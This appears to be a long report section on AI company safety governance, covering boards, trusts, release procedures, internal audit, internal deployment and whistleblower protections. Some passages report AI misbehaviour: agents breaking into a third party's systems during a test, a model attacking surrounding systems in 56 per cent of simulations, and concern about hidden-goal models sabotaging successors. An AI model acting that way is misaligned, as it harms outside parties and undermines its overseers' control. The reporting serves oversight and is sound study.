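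The arrangement will change again as the founders leave. Their share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but describes it as a good governance body, not an AI safety body. The safety policy could therefore depend mostly on the founders for many years, then on trustees who may never have had to overrule anyone.

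Public shareholders who hold at least $2 million in stock, about 24,000 shares at the offering price, can still sue over the balance that a public benefit corporation must strike. But a shareholder who thought the company had neglected safety would have to overcome the business judgment rule, and most people with that much money in Anthropic probably want it to launch more.

Google DeepMind and xAI have no comparable guardian. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary company in which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes through a special class of shares. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation, but it gave up that status, and his rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026. SpaceX went public that June, and Musk remains its chief executive and controlling shareholder. Outside investors would struggle to make Page and Brin or Musk drop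 a safety policy they wanted to keep, but nobody inside either company has an independent right to hold them to one.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained in 2017 why a company might abandon a policy that most of its shareholders approve of. Suppose an AI company with many small shareholders follows the example policy, and a bidder offers to buy the company and drop the policy. One shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling, but would give up $5,000 to keep the policy if the decision were theirs alone. If their shares have only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing the offer means giving up about $1,000 for an expected benefit of 50 cents. Every shareholder could reason this way and sell, although each would have refused if they had felt responsible for the result.

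Hart and Zingales call the tendency to shed social commitments in this way "amoral drift". It can happen without a takeover, because directors who fear a bid may drop the policy first. Many directors also wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise the share price. Hart and Zingales suggest that founders could write social commitments into the charter, give some shares extra votes, or entrench a board like that of a charitable foundation, and Anthropic now has a version of all three.

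The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that these defences guard against the wrong people. AI companies pay employees and suppliers partly in equity, which makes them what the chapter calls "superstakeholders". They gain from rising profits as shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or computing power. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of employees' shares in 2023 and early 2024. Employees who expected a rise like that had a strong financial reason in November 2023 to want the company kept intact.

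This explains why the board's independence from shareholders didn't save it. It is less certain that money motivated the staff, and the chapter acknowledges that its account of OpenAI is speculative. Many employees may have trusted Altman, or resented a decision the board had barely explained. Employees without equity would also have had reason to fear losing their jobs, although AI researchers could easily find new ones.

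One remedy is to make equity depend on safety. Employees could receive more shares after three years if the company met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. Directors who had already drifted towards profit might set easy targets, so the chapter suggests an outside referee instead, such as Anthropic's trust. Timing is harder to fix. If a researcher's work contributes to a disaster ten years later, the shares will have paid out long before, and few recruits would agree to wait that long for them.

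A company could also pay employees and suppliers in cash and borrow the money on unusual terms. Legal scholars have proposed bonds that a company needn't repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap loans that turn into equity if the founders abandon the mission. Both would make straying from the mission expensive for existing shareholders. But the company still has to find lenders, and OpenAI justified its restructuring by saying that donations and capped-profit investment couldn't cover the cost of its research.

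Anthropic's listing lets employees sell their shares on a public exchange, and those who sell and invest elsewhere have less money at stake in the next launch. But the listing also gives employees a formal vote on some matters through Class E stock, adding to the power they already have because they are hard to replace. That vote could strengthen or weaken a safety policy, depending on what the employees want.

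### Guardians who do too much

The theory of amoral drift predicts that people appointed to protect a mission will give way to profit. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but think such people can also do too much. They study "self-appointed mission guardians", who can override investors without being chosen by them. Nobody can write a precise contract for benefiting humanity, so guardians have no financial incentive to do it well. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may harm both investors and their own mission at the same time, a result they call "double trouble". They find only three companies where guardians could override investors to pursue a mission that conflicts sharply with profit.

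| Company | Guardians | What they control | Can investors remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Independent directors who choose their successors | The social mission and the integrity of the brand | No |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's directors | The company's board, major transactions and safety decisions | No |
| Anthropic | Trustees who elect one another | A majority of the company's board | By a supermajority, but the founders' votes now matter |

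When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to the arrangement in the first row and kept control of operations and finance. The two sides settled their conflicts privately for about two decades. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Customers organised counter-boycotts, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever and the directors went to court. Gioino reports that Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion of market value over the following months.

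Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales of its ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls because they thought the sales were incompatible with the company's social mission. Their attempt led its parent company, Unilever, to give an Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently in 2022. Unilever later moved its ice cream business into a separate company so that the directors' decisions could no longer hurt Unilever.

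Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors removed Altman partly for safety reasons, but he came back and most of them left. Prominent researchers, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later departed to start rival companies. Fried and Reiter expect Anthropic's guardians to be more cautious because investors can dismiss them. Anthropic later disclosed the founders' 50.1 per cent vote, which weakens this part of their argument. The founders might still restrain the trustees, but not necessarily to protect investors.

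Two failures are a small sample, and each has other possible explanations. Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 after it tried to buy a consumer health business at a price investors disliked, so the boycott doesn't explain the whole loss. Ben & Jerry's directors served a social mission that covered many causes, whereas a committee that only checks whether S works has much less room to start an unexpected dispute. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians might work well at some companies indefinitely. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.

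It is also hard to know whether OpenAI's board made the company less safe. We would have to know what would have happened if the directors had done nothing, and Altman would have remained chief executive in that case too. The departures may have weakened safety work at OpenAI, but researchers who leave can continue such work elsewhere. A supporter of guardians could argue that the directors failed because the staff and Microsoft could overpower them, so perhaps they needed better preparation and more allies rather than less authority.

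Giving founders control is another way to resist investors, and possibly a safer one. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders usually own a lot of stock, so their interests overlap with investors' in a way that trustees' don't. The strongest companies may also be the ones that can persuade investors to accept weak voting rights. The figures suggest that investors can do well without control, but they are weak evidence of how investors would fare under guardians who are willing to sacrifice profit.

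Fried and Reiter also argue that, even if neither failure occurs, guardians at one or two AI companies may achieve little, because competitors without guardians will take the profitable opportunities those companies give up. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its general commitment to pause. If this is right, a careful board needs rules that apply to its competitors as well.

### A safety committee on every board

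The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose a rule of this kind, which would require AI companies to have an AI safety committee on their boards. The rule would cover companies such as Alphabet and SpaceX, which have no guardians and no reason to install any. It would also make particular directors answerable for safety, so they couldn't later say they had assumed somebody else was looking into it.

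OpenAI and Anthropic already have such committees. OpenAI's belongs to the foundation and can block the company's actions. Anthropic's is part of the company's own board, and KSL names two members, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, which gives them some independence from the founders. The trust's power over the board also exempts Anthropic from the stock-exchange requirement that its nominating committee be independent, and the company has put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

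A legal requirement to have a committee would achieve little if the committee could only give advice, or if a controlling shareholder could replace any member who objected to a launch. For the example policy, the committee would need the power to hold back a model that had passed T until its members were satisfied with S, and the members would need some protection from dismissal while they decided. The committee wouldn't need the power to remove the chief executive, the step that set OpenAI's staff against its board. A delay harms employees and investors less than a change of leader, so they are more likely to accept it.

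Directors who meet a few times a year can't test a model for dangerous capabilities or attack its safeguards themselves. They depend on the company's staff to tell them when a safeguard has failed. If everyone who briefs them works for the executive who wants to launch, the directors may approve a dangerous model without learning of a reason to stop it.

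## Decision rights, risk functions and audit inside the company

A board can hear about a failed safeguard only if people lower down the company run the right test, interpret the result correctly and pass it on. Suppose an AI company finishes training a model on 1 April and plans to launch it on 1 June. It follows the example policy and has split the release decision into five steps.

| Step | Who decides | Who can block the launch | What goes on record |
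|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model for T | Head of evaluations | Head of evaluations, by withholding a result | Test plan, scores and model version |
| Decide whether it has passed T | Safety officer | Safety officer | The officer's reading of T, with reasons |
| Report to the release committee | Safety manager | Committee, by asking for more evidence | The summary and the full test report |
| Judge S and any exceptions | Release committee | Safety officer | Votes, reasons and the end date of each exception |
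| Launch | Release manager | Release manager | A signed checklist naming the model version |

Every step has an owner and leaves a record, but the policy can still fail at any of them.

### From test result to launch

The evaluation team needs four weeks to test for T. Testing starts on 1 May because researchers kept improving the model through April, and a laboratory exercise overruns until 8 June. The sales team has already promised customers the model on 1 June, so the head of evaluations is under pressure to report whatever results exist by then. The record will show that the team tested the model, and only someone who compares the results with the test plan will notice the missing exercise. The company could avoid this by waiting for the results before setting a launch date, but customers would then get much less notice.

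A test run on time can also be too weak. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it attempt a task several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have made it badly underestimate its models. But repeated attempts can change a result greatly. A model that succeeds in 20 per cent of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89 per cent of the time. A company that set the mark for T at 50 per cent would reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure it used.

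The safety officer then has to decide what the scores mean. A model passes T when it gives real help to a person with basic technical training. Suppose that, with the model's help, volunteers with biology degrees could complete the dangerous task but volunteers without degrees couldn't. The model has passed T only if a biology degree counts as basic training. Anthropic's own policy addresses this by giving an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. Without such a definition, an officer could defend either reading, and one who chooses after seeing the results, shortly before the launch, may well choose the convenient one.

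Real thresholds leave similar room for judgment. Under its first policy, Anthropic replaced some placeholder tests of model autonomy with tests it considered better, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. So it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which partly overlapped with the analysis it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold. This takes extra work, but makes less depend on how the company interprets an ambiguous result.

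Test results can also lose important details as they are passed up to decision-makers. Suppose a tester reports that four of fifty attacks got past S and that one of them produced complete instructions for a weapon. The safety manager writes in a summary that S blocked 92 per cent of attacks, and the release committee sees a slide that reads "S in place, minor issues". Nobody has lied, but the committee doesn't know about the weapon instructions. A company can attach the test report to the summary and have the tester attend the meeting, though neither helps much if the committee has only ten minutes for the item.

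Suppose the committee does read the report and decides that S isn't ready. The head of product proposes an exception: twenty large customers could use the model for a month as a "preview" while engineers repair S. This might be reasonable, since OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists limiting access to trusted users among the possible safeguards. But if the head of product can approve previews alone, the person who most wants the launch can exempt it from the policy. Somebody else should have to agree that vetting these customers is an adequate substitute for S. The exception also needs an end date, or the company may extend the preview every month and add customers each time.

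Finally, engineers may retrain the model on 28 May to make it more helpful, and the company then launches a model nobody has tested. The release manager can catch this by comparing the version on the checklist with the version in the test report. Retesting after every small change would be very slow. OpenAI's framework covers minor updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but somebody has to run at least a quick test to find that out.

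### Three lines of defence

In most of these failures, people were checking their own work, or nobody was checking it. Banks and many other companies try to prevent this by dividing responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, works out how an AI company could do the same:

- Operating teams build and sell the product, and they manage its risks. In the example, these are the research and product teams.
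- Risk and compliance staff write procedures, supply expertise that the operating teams lack, and challenge their decisions. The safety officer belongs here.
- Internal audit checks the work of both groups and reports what it finds to the board.

The model makes the people who want the launch the first to be responsible for its safety. They know the product best and can fix it, and a research lead who can leave safety to another department has less reason to think about it. Schuett would give ultimate responsibility to the executive in charge of research or product development, and advises against splitting it between several executives.

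The place of a technical safety team is less obvious. Schuett observes that such teams rarely think of themselves as managing the company's risk, and suggests that dedicated risk staff should challenge the operating teams instead. If the people who test for T also helped train the model, they are part of the operating side, and someone else needs to question their results.

Internal audit here means a permanent unit that is independent of management, not any check by employees. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether people follow the safety framework or only complete the paperwork. At the example company, they could discover that the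 laboratory exercise was missing, or trace the finding of four successful attacks from the test report to the slide. They shouldn't approve launches, because they would then have to audit their own decisions.

An audit unit causes delays, and senior managers can find informal ways to influence it. It also depends on the ability of its staff, and few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett thinks companies should hire some auditors and teach them about AI, and train some AI specialists as auditors. He also discusses OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, when directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. An audit unit could have given them another source of information, though Schuett doesn't claim that it would have changed the outcome.

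How long an audit's findings stay useful depends on what the auditors examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance (such as who can override a safety decision). Findings about a model go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around its safeguards, whereas release procedures change slowly. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, an auditor who examined one model a year would miss about two out of three, but a yearly audit of how the company grants exceptions could still be worthwhile.

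Auditors can judge the tests much better if they can see the model's logs and code, but each additional person with access increases the risk that someone will leak or steal them. The company could employ a head of audit who sees everything and hire outside specialists who see only what they need. An entirely external team might be more independent, but the company would probably show it less.

### Evidence from banks and other industries

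The three-lines model is popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 per cent said so, including 96 per cent of those at financial institutions. But auditors have an interest in reporting that their employer takes auditing seriously, and a company can adopt the model formally without following it in practice.

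Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines together reduce risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone, which several studies link to stronger internal controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud. However, a false invoice is probably easier to recognise than a badly designed test for T. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany compared business units with and without audits, and found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. The sample was small, and perceived risk can fall while actual risk doesn't. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark found that those whose operating teams and risk staff followed the model more closely did better financially, but this is weak evidence about safety.

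Failures of risk management helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–08, and regulators began to recommend the model more widely afterward. The model existed before the crisis and has failed to prevent other scandals since. Schuett treats this record as weak evidence against the model, because the companies involved may have applied it badly.

In 2015, Arndorfer and Minto identified several such weaknesses in the model. Companies rewarded operating staff for profits more than for avoiding risk. Risk staff were often too close to the people they were meant to challenge, and often lacked the skills to challenge them. The quality of audits depended on who carried them out. All of this could happen at an AI company. For example, a compliance officer hired from a bank might not know that an AI model's score can depend on how many attempts it gets.

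Critics also object that the model blurs responsibility. Davies and Zhivitskaya wrote in a 2018 article that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Suppose one careful checker would catch 80 per cent of serious failures. Three equally careful checkers, working independently, would together miss only 0.8 per cent. But if each relaxes because the others will also look, and catches only 40 per cent, the three will together miss about 22 per cent, more than the 20 per cent that one careful checker would miss. Three checkers also do no better than one if they all read the same incomplete summary.

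These figures support having several checks only if each checker has their own evidence and is responsible for a particular decision. For example, the safety officer should be responsible for the reading of T whether or not an auditor later reviews it. Arndorfer and Minto proposed adding a fourth line for banks, made up of regulators and external auditors who work closely with internal audit. That might bring in new evidence, but it would also give everyone inside the company another check to rely on.

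### Officers and advisory groups at AI companies

Anthropic gives one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, an unusual range of powers. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, interprets the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, and monitors whether there are enough resources to carry it out. Under the July 2026 version, the chief executive and the officer must both approve each Risk Report, and together they make the "ultimate determination" about deployment plans that depend on it. This appears to give the officer a veto, but the policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree, and it doesn't protect the officer from dismissal.

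The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision only after it is made. The board could presumably overrule the officer and the chief executive, but by then the model might already be in use. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board's approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability. This would be a small burden if few models reached that level.

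Anthropic also reviews its own compliance regularly, and commissions an outside review about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right. For instance, they could confirm that the officer had signed a report without assessing whether the officer's reading of a threshold made sense. The policy doesn't describe an audit unit in Schuett's sense, which would report directly to the board.

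At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to deploy the model. The group makes the final decision only on whether OpenAI's framework covers a model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all other final decisions and can accept whatever risk remains. The framework doesn't let the group "filibuster", so leadership can also decide without its participation. Leadership chooses the chair and appoints members for one-year terms, so a member who recommends too many delays may not get a second term. The board can reverse leadership's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

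In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis for its internal practice. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, which it now judged sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

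OpenAI delayed a valuable model while it worked on safeguards, but it is harder to tell how far the framework constrained the company. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In September the company described in general terms what the safeguards had to achieve. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to get round the cybersecurity rules, up from 59 per cent for an earlier model. Other safeguards were supposed to catch what the model didn't refuse. But OpenAI didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low, and it didn't report in that announcement what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, so outsiders can't tell whether leadership followed the group's advice.

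Less is known about the other companies' arrangements. When Schuett looked at Google DeepMind, its Responsibility and Safety Council was mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles, and no team seemed to manage the company's risks as a whole. Executives at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could presumably overrule the council. Large technology companies such as Alphabet have long had internal audit departments, but Schuett found in 2022 that these often neglected the risks of AI to society. Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about posts on the company's social networks, so it isn't a check on model releases. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to deployment, and Elon Musk can overrule any internal reviewer there.

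### Models in use before any launch

The example policy applies only to releases. If a model passes T in March, the company can use it for months to write code, run experiments and help train its successor without breaking the policy, even if S is never ready. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that outsiders get no signal when a company starts using a model internally. A public release lets customers and researchers find problems and complain about them.

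Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive their developers. In its report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced models will be used inside companies first, possibly with fewer safeguards and more access than the versions customers get. They worry most about a model that secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. If the company used such a model for AI research, the model could plant flaws in later models while appearing to work normally.

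Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies. An Internal Deployment Team of employees would test a model before anyone used it, restrict access and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide whether the company could use the model, who could use it and for what. Security researchers might get full access, for example, and sales staff little or none. The company could also limit how much critical code the model writes without human review. The board could consist of independent experts or, for the most dangerous models, government officials. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an outside board's strength depends on its authority, since the company may be able to dissolve or overrule it.

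These controls would slow the work AI companies most want to accelerate. Researchers constantly try new versions of a model, and they couldn't wait for a board to meet about each one. A company could reserve board review for large increases in capability, but it would then need a quick test to identify them.

An incident in 2026 showed that a model can do harm without being released. During a cybersecurity test, agents run by OpenAI broke into a third party's systems in what the company calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the break-in. It paused some training for two weeks to isolate its systems better and expand monitoring, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It later simulated the situation without the product safeguards. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems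 in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra did so in none.

The incident also makes the example policy harder to extend. "We will not use or release a model that passes T unless S is in place" would be too strict, because the company has to run a model to find out whether it passes T. The policy needs an exception for testing, but the test has to take place somewhere the model can't cause harm.

AI companies' rules now cover some internal use of their models. OpenAI's framework applies to agents used only by its own staff if the agents are substantially more capable than earlier systems. Before OpenAI uses models with High cybersecurity capability on a large scale internally, the framework also requires safeguards against a model acting on its own. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues cited evidence that AI companies weren't monitoring the internal use of their models. By September 2026, OpenAI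 had automated monitors that checked its models' reasoning and actions and could stop them.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including any that the company uses for large-scale autonomous research. If Anthropic decides between reports that a model meets this description, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision, however long staff have already been using the model. For example, if staff began using a model on 1 March and Anthropic made the decision on 1 April, the analysis would not be due until 1 May. Stix and colleagues would have the review done before staff first use the model.

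Anthropic also recommends that every developer of models that could automate AI research restrict what its own staff, including the chief executive, can do with them. This goes further than most release policies, which protect the public from misuse by customers or by people who steal the models. But Anthropic hasn't committed to adopting these restrictions if other developers don't.

### Vetoes, pay, budgets and exceptions

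A company can give its safety officer real influence by granting the officer a veto over launches. But an officer who gets blamed for a disaster and no credit for a successful launch will tend to block too much, and the chief executive may respond by appointing someone more compliant. Limiting the officer to advice reduces these problems, but executives can ignore advice when it matters most. As a compromise, the officer could hold a launch for two weeks, and the chief executive could ask the board to overrule the hold during that time. If the model would earn $5 million a day, the hold would cost up to $70 million, which gives the officer a reason to use it sparingly. The directors would also hear about the dispute before the launch.

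Pay can undermine any of these arrangements. Suppose a head of product gets a $200,000 bonus for launching by the end of June, and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that launching without S will cause a disaster that ends their career. If they value their career at $3 million, they expect to lose $60,000 and gain $200,000, so the launch is worth it to them. This calculation leaves out the harm to the public. The company could make the bonus depend on S passing its tests, but then the head of product would have a reason to want easier tests. Safety staff shouldn't receive launch bonuses, but if they own shares in the company they may still profit from a launch.

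Testers also need staff and computing power. If the evaluation team has to ask the head of research for chips, it competes with the training of the next model, and the head of research can delay a test without forbidding it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether the policy has sufficient resources, while at OpenAI this is leadership's job. A company could instead have the board set the evaluation budget once a year. A fixed budget would waste some money in a year when no model came close to T, and might be too small in a year when three models did.

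Of these measures, requiring written reasons for exceptions would take the least work. The person who grants an exception would have to state which part of the policy it sets aside, what protects the public in the meantime and when the exception ends. Lawyers may object because the document could later be used as evidence against the company, and busy managers may copy the same reasons from one form to the next. But an auditor can still count copied forms. If the company granted twelve exceptions in a year and nine were for the same product, the auditor would know to examine that product, and so would any employee allowed to read the forms.

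## What employees can do when a policy is ignored

An engineer on the evaluation team reads the exception forms and finds that twenty "preview" customers have had access for three months to a model that passes T. S still doesn't work, and nobody has set an end date for the exceptions. What the engineer can demand depends on whether they object as a party to the policy, as an employee who carries it out, or as a member of the public.

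When a policy is ignored, employees who are parties to a joint commitment to follow it have the strongest claim, since on Gilbert's account such parties can hold one another to the commitment. But most staff at a large company probably never became parties, unless the company asked every recruit to accept the policy in front of colleagues.

An employee who isn't a party to the policy can demand only what the employer owes its staff, such as pay and any protection it has promised to people who report problems. They can refuse to sign a false test report, but they have no further claim if an authorized manager approves the preview. A member of the public can demand that the company obey the law and not endanger people, even if the board repeals the policy.

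OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) mostly treats an objector as an employee with useful information. It lists noncompliance with the company's Preparedness Framework as an "AI Safety Concern". The compliance team reviews such concerns to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which the policy says isn't a formal investigation. So the engineer gets a hearing, but no right to have the framework followed. An *intentional* violation of a safety policy counts as misconduct, which OpenAI does investigate. The engineer could therefore expect a review if executives misread the framework when they approved a preview, but could ask for an investigation if the executives knew they were breaking it.

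### Speaking up inside the company

Raising the problem with a manager is least risky when the manager wants to hear about it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But as Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and the remaining staff may conclude that objecting is risky.

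Reporting anonymously is safer for employees if the channel works. OpenAI says it can't identify people who use its Integrity Line anonymously. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. Its policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, so the company could launch a model before it finishes reviewing a concern.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports insiders, reviewed OpenAI's policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company and found that it significantly or partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But the policy describes no right of appeal, and its promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable because American employers can usually dismiss staff at will.

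Other companies have published less. Anthropic released its procedure for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025, but AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) treats this as only part of a whistleblowing policy. AIWI's *AI Companies* compares OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. Only OpenAI has published its full policy, and none of the six publishes outcomes, so outsiders can't tell whether an anonymous report has ever stopped a launch. Publishing such figures is feasible, since 54 per cent of the 70 Dutch firms in a 2024 study did so. Many of the current and former AI company staff AIWI interviewed didn't know about or understand their employer's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder.

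An employee can also try to reach the board. At OpenAI, the compliance team may pass a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the policy gives the employee no direct route there. Mikita Balesni, a researcher who says he helped broker a commitment between companies to keep AI models' reasoning understandable, did work with the directors. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) reports that OpenAI later fired him and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

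OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny going beyond their jobs. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Korbak had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. Balesni says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch helps run AIWI and is not neutral, but OpenAI hasn't published evidence for its side either. The case suggests that access to the board gives an employee little security, though it doesn't show that OpenAI punished anyone for approaching directors.

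### Going to a regulator or the press

A regulator can demand documents that a company would refuse to show a journalist. Shane Jones raised concerns inside Microsoft that its image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures, then took the concerns to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate. According to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features.

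AIWI also found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. In one, they said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions of them rather than the ones it released. In another, a leaked Meta document permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors. Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation.

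Leaking anonymously is still risky. OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen the information in a news story. Whistleblowers who win legal cases may still not recover their careers. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at the carmaker Tesla, won two cases and about £10,000 but remained unemployed.

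In all six of AIWI's named cases, the insider tried internal channels first, and the company eventually changed something. These cases probably overstate the usual effect of speaking up, because complaints that change nothing are less likely to become known. AIWI also selected its 22 published cases from more than 70.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The practice apparently dated from 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed.

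Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, left in April 2024 and refused to sign, which put at risk equity worth nearly $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He explained this in an online comment on 11 May, and Vox published an investigation on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman announced that OpenAI wouldn't cancel anyone's vested equity. The company later said that it had never done so and that it would remove the clause from its standard agreements. It also said it would release former employees from the promise not to disparage the company, unless that promise was mutual. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to equity, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including him, had signed off on it.

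The agreements also made former employees' silence less informative to outsiders. If dozens of safety staff leave a company and none of them complains, an observer may conclude that the company keeps its policies. The silence is much weaker evidence if complaining could have cost each of them most of their savings. Only five former employees have publicly confirmed their release from the agreements, so the silence of others may still be hard to interpret.

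In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related criticism, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

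OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a board safety committee. It published its whistleblowing policy that October. In July, OpenAI insiders had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the agreements illegally stopped people from talking to regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman. The SEC has not announced any action.

Anthropic began removing similar terms from its severance agreements in June 2024, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) credits it with publicly renouncing them that July. The dispute continues at Google DeepMind, where many London employees had to sign a non-disparagement clause to get their jobs, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Lawyers may doubt that Google could enforce the clause against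 a whistleblower, but one employee said its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

### Letters, unions and resignation

Letters spread the risk among many people, but a company can ignore a letter that carries no threat. In 2023, about 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave, and the board reinstated Altman within days. In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The signatories didn't say what they would do if the companies refused. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that both companies were negotiating to take on the arrangement that Anthropic had refused.

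A union could bargain over such requests. It could seek a contract that lets employees refuse to approve a launch while a required safeguard is missing. The engineer could then demand compliance under an agreement that the company couldn't cancel on its own. Google employees launched the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021 without seeking formal recognition, so the company had no general duty to bargain with it. At DeepMind, dozens of staff joined a discussion group about the non-disparagement clause, where they could find out who agreed with them but had no power to change the clause.

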